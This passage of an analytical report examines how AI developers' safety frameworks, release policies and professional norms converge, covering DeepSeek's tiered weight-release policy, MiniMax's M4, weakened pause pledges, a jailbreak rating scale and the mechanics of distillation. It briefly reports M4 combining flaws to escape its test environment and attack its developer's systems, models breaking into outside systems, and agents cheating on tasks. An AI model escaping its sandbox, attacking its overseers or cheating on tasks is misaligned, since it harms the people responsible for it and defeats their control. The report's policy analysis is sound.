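So far, law seems to have done more to make developers' documents similar than to make their safeguards similar, and mainly among developers that do business in America or Europe. No study compares developers covered by these laws with similar uncovered ones over the same period, so even the effect on documents is uncertain.

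### The failure that the law presses hardest

Legal pressure focuses most on misuse, especially misuse that could kill many people. The EU has also begun to address smaller-scale misuse. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The same misuse law can push a closed developer towards better monitoring, while an open-weights developer can respond effectively only by training the model differently or withholding the weights.

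Sycophancy has drawn less legislation but more lawsuits. Damages for a death could cost a company far more than California's fines, and these cases concern harm to ordinary users, whom SB 53 barely protects. But lawsuits come after the harm, and courts take years to establish what they will require.

Developers face the least pressure over hallucination, partly because courts often hold the user responsible. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on cases that ChatGPT had invented, while OpenAI paid nothing. In 2025, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI over ChatGPT's false statement that he had embezzled money, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. If other courts agree, developers will be able to avoid much of their legal risk from hallucination by displaying a short warning.

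## Copying between developers

Companies were publishing frontier safety frameworks more than two years before California required any developer to have one. No law forced the early adopters to publish, so the frameworks are a good place to look for imitation, although governments began asking for them almost immediately.

### How one framework became twelve

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to test its models for certain dangerous abilities and to strengthen its safeguards as those abilities appeared. METR, a nonprofit that runs such tests, had introduced the idea earlier that year. OpenAI followed Anthropic in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

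Later that month, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen companies promised to write similar documents. Each agreed to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it couldn't keep below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu AI, both of which had signed in Seoul.

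The first three safety frameworks are fairly consistent with imitation. Anthropic published first, its two closest rivals followed within eight months, and nobody yet had evidence that such policies prevented harm. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. That request may have influenced OpenAI's framework as much as Anthropic's example did.

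Government pressure better explains the next group. Naver, a South Korean internet company, published its framework about a month after the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in the days around the Paris deadline, and xAI issued a draft. These companies could have copied Anthropic at any time in the previous 17 months, so copying alone doesn't explain the timing. The Seoul promises carried no penalty for breaking them, which may be why so many signatories ignored the deadline.

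### What the twelve frameworks share

METR divided the frameworks into nine elements and recorded which companies had included each one.

| Element | Frameworks out of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Oversight of how the company follows the framework | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 | Naver |
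| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all nine elements, while Cohere has four. Every company gave itself a way to change its rules, but a third of them set no conditions for halting development. This fits the theory's prediction that broad commitments spread more easily than specific ones, though cost would also explain it, since halting development costs more than updating a document.

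The table makes the frameworks look more alike than they are, because METR recorded whether an element was present but not how strict it was. xAI and Magic, an American coding startup, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks to judge their models, while most of the others don't.

The companies also chose to address different risks. Most frameworks cover hacking and biological or chemical weapons. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Cohere concentrates on more ordinary harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory output. None of the twelve lists hallucination or sycophancy as a risk in its own right, so a developer could copy any of these frameworks exactly without addressing those two of the three failures.

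Some of the wording in developers' safety frameworks suggests direct copying. OpenAI's highest level of biological risk includes a model that helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", and Microsoft's includes one that helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat". Microsoft also grades risks as low, medium, high and critical, as OpenAI did in its first framework. Amazon calls its limits "Critical Capability Thresholds", which looks like a blend of Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" and Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds". Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, so the language may have spread through business ties as much as through reading rivals' websites.

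Elsewhere, the companies express the same idea in different words. Several frameworks set a threshold at the point where a model could help a near-beginner make a biological weapon. Anthropic's example of such a person has an undergraduate science degree, while G42's has only introductory experience of biology. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. We would expect normative pressure to produce shared concepts in varying language, and METR is the obvious common source. METR also hosts a sample framework, so two later documents could match even if neither company had read the other's.

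Independent reasoning explains less of the similarity between developers than copying does. Many companies might have decided separately to test for hacking and weapons, but nine of them are unlikely to have separately chosen to publish a policy built around capability thresholds. Independent reasoning is a more plausible explanation where a company differs from the others. Cohere, for example, sells mainly to businesses, and its customers probably worry more about insecure code than about pandemics.

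### DeepSeek's three tiers

None of the twelve companies was Chinese. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, which ChinaTechNews reports as the first Chinese policy of its kind designed for open-weights release. (Zhipu AI's framework with Concordia AI, from the same year, also dealt with open models.)

DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It will do this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The results will determine what DeepSeek must do before it publishes the weights.

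| Tier | The model's ability in one area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of the risk against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce it, consideration of a phased release, and approval from the ethics committee |
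| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis documents a safety margin below the red lines, and the ethics committee approves |

DeepSeek doesn't set a model's tier by its overall benchmark rank, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A mediocre model that is unusually good at hacking could therefore be L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

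A model approved for DeepSeek's own service needs separate approval before it can be offered for download. Every model intended for download must also be tested without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its servers. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that DeepSeek distinguishes a model's abilities from its inclinations. A model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so presents a different risk from one that deceives them readily.

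DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that members will come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts. So most of the people deciding whether to delay a release will work for the company that wants to release it. But DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases, which should help somewhat.

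One weakness of the tiers is that they compare models with each other. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is slightly better at hacking than any other open model, which makes it L2. If Moonshot then publishes a better one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 although it is as dangerous as before. Özcan and colleagues had objected to the same kind of shifting baseline in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. The rule would also have allowed most past releases. In Concordia AI's tests, the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro was below the best open models in every area, so it would probably have been L1.

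Outsiders will have trouble checking the higher tiers because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. However, future model cards must state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish the model.

### What DeepSeek borrowed

The general design of DeepSeek's policy was familiar by 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all tied stricter safeguards to greater abilities, and OpenAI already had an internal group that reviewed its thresholds. Because DeepSeek wrote its policy later, it had a dozen published examples to choose from.

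DeepSeek's vocabulary for AI risk resembles the EU's. In a passage quoted by IT之家, DeepSeek notes that people call these dangers systemic or frontier risks, then adopts "systemic risk", the term in the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek also refers to "high-impact" dual-use capabilities, and the Act defines systemic risk by reference to "high-impact capabilities". DeepSeek's four areas of risk closely match the four that the EU's code of practice specifies as systemic. These overlaps are unlikely to be a coincidence, but they don't show that DeepSeek copied the European text directly, because it could have got the categories through a Chinese risk framework that it also cites.

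Other parts of the policy follow from publishing weights. A closed developer doesn't need separate approval for downloads or a test of how its model behaves on a stranger's computer. DeepSeek had precedents for using open models as a point of comparison. OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with models people could already download, and METR (2025) hosts a framework text with a security rule that applies only to models at least as capable as some open-weights model. Sorting every release into tiers this way seems to be new.

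Each of the three pressures could explain some of the policy:

- **Coercive pressure** may account for the European vocabulary and some of the timing. DeepSeek's models are available in Europe, where the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. At home, Xi Jinping called in July for AI developers to be open and, in the same speech, for AI to be secure and controllable, as Webster recounts. In October, an account linked to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had cleared export controls and could take their models abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. Both companies announced new safety measures about six weeks later. Officials might have asked for these measures, but the sequence alone doesn't prove it.
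- **Mimetic pressure** best explains the tiers and the decision to publish a policy at all. It is less convincing as an account of why DeepSeek acted in December. 刘 sets the policy beside a description of risk management that OpenAI published on 18 November, but a company would struggle to write such a policy and set up a committee in two weeks.
- **Normative pressure** probably came through outside safety specialists. DeepSeek had hired Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro, and the results came out about a week before the policy. Concordia AI also helped write the Chinese framework that DeepSeek cites.

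Independent reasoning explains the tests without filters at least as well as any of these, since any developer that thought about publishing weights would realize that its filters would not be included. The policy is too new for anyone to know whether DeepSeek will follow it. The first real test will come when a model reaches L3 while a rival is about to publish a similar model.

### MiniMax's restricted release

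MiniMax launched M4, a 2.74-trillion-parameter model, in the same week. It first offered the model through its own service and said it would publish the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hoped to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

MiniMax also left some of M4's abilities out of the general release. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that only a limited number of Chinese research institutions will get them. During testing and training, M4 had broken published encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks and found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It had also combined several flaws to escape its test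 environment and attack MiniMax's systems, which the company then strengthened.

MiniMax says M4 is at the frontier of Chinese and open models, but Antipov (2026), in *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков*, reports that the company admits M4 is well behind the best foreign models. If M4 is also well behind them at hacking, it would be L2 under DeepSeek's policy. MiniMax's delay and evaluations are roughly what that tier requires.

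MiniMax can't have copied DeepSeek's policy because the two announcements came too close together. It is more likely to have copied Zhipu AI, which had held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August for similar reasons. The companies may also have reacted separately to the same development, since a model that attacks its own developer's network is a good reason for caution regardless of what other developers do. Ma writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new restrictions too. This suggests a broader change among Chinese developers, though a state newspaper has an interest in presenting them as responsible.

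Once the weights are public, the restriction on M4's abilities will last only if MiniMax has removed the abilities from the published version or made them very hard to recover.

### Weaker promises to pause

Developers can also follow each other in loosening their rules. METR's comparison includes some strong commitments from 2025. Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" abilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risk, and it required safeguards during development for a model with "Critical" abilities.

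By April 2025, the three leading developers had written exceptions into their safety frameworks. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its model would then add little to the total risk. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it might adopt its protocols only if others adopted similar ones, reasoning that some safeguards do little for society unless every developer uses them. Two months later, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

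In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. By June, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause.

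Competition probably supplied the motive for the three exceptions, and imitation made it easier to act on. The exceptions appeared one after another within about six months, which suggests imitation, but they share little wording, and any company in a race could work out for itself that stopping alone would put it at a disadvantage. Once the company best known for promising restraint had qualified its promise, its rivals could do the same without looking reckless. Briscoe and Safford found a similar effect when a former opponent adopted a contested practice.

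These clauses also make developers' safeguards depend on one another more than ordinary copying would. If OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on Google's, and Google's depend partly on everyone else's, one developer's failure can release the others from their promises. Such clauses could help hold the field to a common standard if governments or the companies themselves checked compliance, but at present each company decides whether its rivals have done enough.

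The companies have sometimes been stricter in practice than their written commitments require. OpenAI paused training of some internal models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, as 刘 reports. Both slowed down after weakening their promises to do so, whereas institutional theorists usually worry about organisations that don't keep their promises. Neither pause shows that the companies would stop for long if a rival kept going. Ma reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a pause by American companies in December unless it was part of a global one that included China.

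### OpenAI's return to open weights

Developers copy each other's release practices as well as their safety rules. OpenAI had not published the weights of a new general-purpose language model since GPT-2 in 2019 when DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 and attracted worldwide attention. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though not all of his colleagues agreed. OpenAI announced in March that it would release an open model, and published gpt-oss in August.

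Altman's quick response suggests that DeepSeek's success influenced him. OpenAI may have wanted to look like a successful rival, but it also had a commercial reason to respond, because DeepSeek was drawing customers' attention with a model they could run without paying OpenAI. OpenAI copied only part of DeepSeek's approach, publishing a weaker model and keeping its best ones closed. Meta moved in the opposite direction and closed its strongest model.

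OpenAI may later have influenced DeepSeek also. OpenAI tested gpt-oss as an attacker might use it, without the protections of OpenAI's own service, and DeepSeek now plans to test its models without server filters. DeepSeek's test is milder because turning off the filters leaves the model's refusals in place, whereas OpenAI also trained its model to misbehave before measuring the danger.

### Practices that rivals can't easily copy

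Some common parts of a safety framework make little sense for open-weights models. Eleven of the twelve companies METR covers promise to protect their models' weights from theft. An open-weights developer can do this before release, and should if it wants time for testing, but protection is pointless once anyone can download the weights. Conditions for halting deployment are similarly of little use after release, so DeepSeek had to place its main decisions before publication.

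Cost is another obstacle. Tests that draw out a model's full abilities were the rarest element in METR's comparison, and they are among the hardest to do well. Testers need time, computing power and enough skill to get more out of a model than an ordinary user would. A small developer can easily copy a paragraph promising such tests, but it may not be able to afford the staff to run them. A developer that waits for outside evaluators also loses sales, particularly if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime.

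Secrecy limits copying even between wealthy closed developers. A company can learn from a rival's framework that the rival monitors accounts for signs of hacking, but not which patterns lead to a ban, how often the system accuses innocent customers, or which earlier approaches failed. Developers have good reason to hide some of these details, since criminals could use them too. Most of the details are in internal documents and in the experience of the people who built the system, so a company may learn more by hiring one of those people than by reading everything the rival has published.

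## Shared professional standards

An engineer who moves to a rival may bring firm ideas about which tests a responsible developer runs and when it should delay a release. If most people in a field share such ideas, the resulting normative pressure can spread a practice even when no law requires it and no successful company has set the example.

Unlike lawyers and doctors, AI safety researchers don't need a licence, and no professional association can bar them from practising if they approve a dangerous release. Their standards therefore have to spread through training, hiring, published research, industry bodies and outside testers, which don't all reach the same developers.

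### Training and changes of employer

Several fellowships prepare people for AI safety work. MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars), one of the best known, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for several months. Its mentors have included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Fellows learn which dangers their mentors take seriously and what their mentors accept as evidence, and they can bring those views to any employer. But because of who the mentors are, fellows are more likely to absorb the outlook of a closed developer than that of an open-weight developer such as Mistral or DeepSeek.

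Zeki Data, a British firm, tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that 25% of those who left Google DeepMind in the preceding year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, a total of 60% to three large American developers.

Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic therefore seems to pick up more habits from these rivals through hiring than it passes on to them. If its own practices spread, they probably do so mainly in other ways, such as through its published framework.

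Neither count separates safety specialists from other technical staff. Someone who can train a huge model may know little about how a former employer tested for biological risks. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, yet the company had no published safety framework in mid-2026. Two other former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection, the American open-weights developer, whose safety record is too short to judge.

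Safety specialists move between developers too. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI until May 2024, then joined Anthropic to do similar work. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety with research. The merger could spread safety norms among the people who build the models, but it could also leave safety staff answering to a manager who cares more about the next release.

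### Researchers who press their employers

The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had little power over products. Leading AI researchers have much more because they are hard to replace. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers and other employees say they helped change the company's attitude to regulation. The company had resisted regulation but later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology, and public hostility to AI gave executives another reason to adapt. In October, the company fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi interprets as a sign that its tolerance for dissent is limited.

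Researchers have also organised across companies. A petition published in July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asks the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list of 1,134 signatories on the day of publication. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62 and all other employers 18. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) relays a slightly later count that puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, and notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. People in the profession therefore do share opinions across companies, but mostly across four of them. Chinese researchers had little reason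 to sign a request to the American government, so their views can't be inferred from their absence.

### Published research

Papers can reach every developer, including those that hire nobody from the leading companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback and 24% were about understanding models' inner workings. Only three were mainly about making models honest.

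Training with human feedback began as a safety technique, and developers of all kinds now use it. But as Delaney and colleagues point out, it also makes chatbots more useful, so its popularity is poor evidence of a professional norm. Widespread adoption of methods that only make a model safer would be better evidence.

Companies can also withhold what their researchers learn. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers and made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products. A smaller developer whose model has the same weakness then has to find it alone.

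### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to a professional association, although its members are companies rather than individuals. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and it announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. In mid-2025 it still had those six members, and xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not belong to it.

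To join the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Membership* page, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, have review processes that can delay a release, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. These conditions exclude small developers and any company that hasn't already accepted part of the norm. Companies that release open weights can still join, and Meta was publishing the weights of its main models when it did.

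Members of the Frontier Model Forum have fuller safety frameworks than non-members. In METR's comparison of twelve companies, five of the six members had all nine elements, against one of the six non-members. The sample is small and the members are mostly richer, so membership may not explain the difference. The Forum published a brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024, three months before Amazon, Meta and Microsoft released theirs around the Paris deadline. This timing suggests that the Forum helped these companies decide what to include, but that governments probably determined when they published.

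The Frontier Model Forum has concentrated almost entirely on misuse and other severe risks. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, on subjects such as biological safety tests, hacking and the security of model weights. None has hallucination or sycophancy in its title.

In November 2026 the Forum released a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens it to CVSS, the scale that security specialists use for software flaws. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains, assessors score four things:

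- how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do
- how wide a range of abilities it unlocks
- how easily someone can use it
- how easily someone can discover it

The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December. The ratings are mainly meant to help developers decide which jailbreaks to address first. That is more useful to closed developers, since open-weights developers can't fix copies already downloaded.

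Members of the Frontier Model Forum also share information privately. Under a March 2025 agreement, described in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, they tell each other about jailbreaks, attackers and dangerous abilities. DeepSeek and Mistral are not members, so they may not hear about an attack that also works on their models.

### International standards

Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have a wider membership. ISO's joint AI committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as their case study. The interviewees respected these bodies but said few companies had adopted their AI standards.

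One reason is that an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, long enough for a developer to replace its models several times. Another is that companies don't need these standards to make their products work. Internet companies had to agree on technical rules so their networks could connect, but a chatbot works without a common test for bias.

Participation is also uneven. Large technology companies can pay people to work on standards full time and place experts on several national committees, while civil society groups struggle to attend meetings. Yet interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that the traditional bodies standardise well-established management practices and leave the newest testing methods to faster organisations, such as the Forum and government AI institutes. Developers outside the Forum have no vote in it, so this division would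 give its members more influence over the methods that change fastest.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators can test models from developers that belong to no association, because anyone with access to a model can test it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for harmful abilities, had published reports on 78 model releases by late 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how often jailbreaks get models to help with chemical or biological weapons, and how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

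A test also reflects a view of what good behaviour is. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a developer can't score well by making its model refuse everything. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) went further and proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. If customers start asking for such scores, developers will have a commercial reason to follow professional opinion about good practice.

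Evaluators can affect how a company's models behave without changing how the company works. A developer may train its model to pass a popular test and leave its other safety work unchanged. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder to train a model to pass its tests.

### China's safety institutions

Chinese developers also have professional institutions. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that builds its own models, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Developers can routinely release a model below the yellow line, but should strengthen safeguards for one between the lines and stop developing or deploying one past the red line. The laboratory tested recent models and found that none had crossed a red line.

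The design is similar to that of the American frameworks, and Concordia AI has since worked with both Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. This suggests that a small group of specialists can spread the same ideas to several companies.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to attack their own models to find serious dangers and to be open about what the models can do. CAICT, a government research institute, helps run the alliance, so companies may have signed partly to please officials. Developers have published safety results for few Chinese models, so the promise of openness has had little visible effect.

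*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes visitors' differing impressions of the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Graylin found that the leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter and give safety research little priority. His contacts argued that American chip restrictions make this worse, because a company short of computing power is more likely to cut back on testing. These contacts have an obvious interest in making that argument, though testing does use scarce chips.

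Triolo found that the safety community had matured quickly. The Shanghai laboratory builds testing tools, institutes in Beijing study which risks to test for, and developers attend the same workshops. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's unreleased model. The laboratory also makes its own models, so it would be judging competitors. The two accounts are compatible if China's safety profession is growing mainly in institutes and has so far had less influence inside the companies that decide on releases.

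### Openness as a safety measure

Some safety specialists think publishing model weights contributes to safety. In October 2023, more than 1,800 people signed a letter from Mozilla and Columbia University that called openness "an antidote not a poison". In November 2024, the two organisations brought together more than 45 specialists in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety.

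*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) sets out the participants' reasoning. Publishing a model's weights opens it to outside scrutiny and gives companies that build on it control of their own safeguards, which an unexpected update then can't break. Communities can choose filters that suit their language and culture instead of accepting the judgement of a few firms. The paper also draws on computer security, where most specialists think that publishing tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway.

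The participants found that safety tools duplicate each other and often don't work together, so someone building on an open model has to assemble protections that usually come built into a closed service. They also found that there are too few tests for languages other than English and for models that handle images or sound, and that AI agents are poorly defended against malicious instructions.

The paper's 20 named authors include employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or a Chinese developer. This network therefore includes Mistral, which is not in the Frontier Model Forum, and overlaps with the Forum at Google and Meta.

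### One profession or two communities

AI safety specialists may belong to a single profession whose norms reach some firms late. Specialists in America and China worry about much the same severe risks and test for them in similar ways, which supports this view. Even open-weights developers have begun to accept restraint. Zhipu AI and MiniMax delayed releases for safety work, and under its policy DeepSeek would not release the weights of its most dangerous models. If the profession is shared, a developer such as Mistral lags because it has less money, weaker models or fewer safety staff.

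Alternatively, there may be two communities, one that prizes restraint in release and one that prizes openness. People in both know about the same incidents but draw opposite lessons from them. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes how, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that open models would strengthen defenders, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests. More safety training won't end the disagreement if it is about who should hold power over AI.

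The two views lead to different predictions:

| Event | If there is one profession | If there are two communities |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weights developer hires many more safety specialists | It delays or withholds more models | It publishes better tests and tools, but releases weights as readily as before |
| Its model becomes as dangerous as the best closed ones | It keeps the weights private | It publishes them with the best protection it can build in |
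| Ten years pass | Rules on release grow alike | Testing methods grow alike, but rules on release don't |

If there are two communities, the letters of July 2026 suggest that the division runs within companies as well as between them. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed Huang's letter in support of open weights, while many of their employees signed the petition on slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his researchers had helped shape the petition. Anthropic didn't sign Huang's letter, but the blogger Simon Willison quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

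So far, AI developers seem to largely share professional standards for testing for severe misuse, but they seem split into two communities over whether to publish model weights. Business interests could explain much of this split. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Meta praised openness for years, then kept its strongest model private. Chinese executives told Graylin that Alibaba's decision to close some of its models was also commercial. DeepSeek's rule for its highest tier would be a better test of professional norms, because following it could require the company to withhold a model it would otherwise want to publish.

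## What distillation passes on and what it drops

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. It can make two models behave alike even if their developers share no laws, staff or opinions about openness. Companies often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Rivals can also distill those large models, with or without permission.

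### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer chooses prompts, such as programming problems. It sends them to the teacher, collects the answers and usually discards the bad ones, such as code that doesn't run. It then trains the student to predict each remaining answer one token at a time, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens.

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Let x be the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on the tokens of the teacher's answer, and q the probability that the student gives to a token. The loss for one answer is

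−Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is large when the student finds the teacher's words unlikely. A developer that can also see p, the teacher's own probability for every possible next token v, can use a fuller loss, known as the KL divergence:

Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · log [ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

It reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every step.

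Suppose the teacher is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the first loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51, and training pushes the student's probability for "Canberra" towards 1. The second loss is about 0.23 and pushes it towards the teacher's 0.9. A developer that asked the teacher the same question thousands of times would see "Sydney" in about a tenth of the answers and could estimate the teacher's probabilities from them. On average the two losses differ only by a constant that the student can't affect, but learning from text takes many more samples.

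Outsiders who distill a model usually have only the text it produces. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues explain in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that a closed developer's interface hides the model's next-token probabilities, training data and architecture. Anyone can compute an open-weights teacher's probabilities, but a student from another family may split text into different tokens, which makes the two sets of probabilities hard to line up.

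### What the choice of prompts leaves out

A developer might copy 100,000 exchanges from a closed model. Suppose this teacher model refuses one coding task in 2,000, and one in 200 of its coding answers includes some form of "I don't know," while it refuses 95% of plainly harmful requests. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how much the copied data depends on the prompts.

| What the teacher does | All prompts are coding tasks | 2% are harmful requests |
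|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 50 | 1,949 |
| Admits ignorance | 500 | 490 |
| Answers normally | 99,450 | 97,561 |

From the first set, the student can learn to write code and to explain it in the teacher's manner. It would learn little about how to respond to a question about poisons from only fifty refusals, all of which concern code. The refusals may not even be used in training, since a developer that keeps only working code will discard them.

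The second set has nearly 40 times as many refusals, enough for the student to learn to decline blunt requests for help with a crime. But if all 2,000 harmful prompts are blunt, the student gets no examples of how the teacher handles harder cases, such as a nurse asking about a fatal dose. The extra prompts don't help with hallucination. Admissions of ignorance fall slightly because harmful requests replaced some coding tasks.

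A developer that wanted the student to admit ignorance would need to add questions the teacher can't answer. Even then, the student would learn the limits of the teacher's knowledge, and the teacher knows more than the student does. A rival that wants a model that codes better has little reason to pay for these extra prompts.

### The first imitation models

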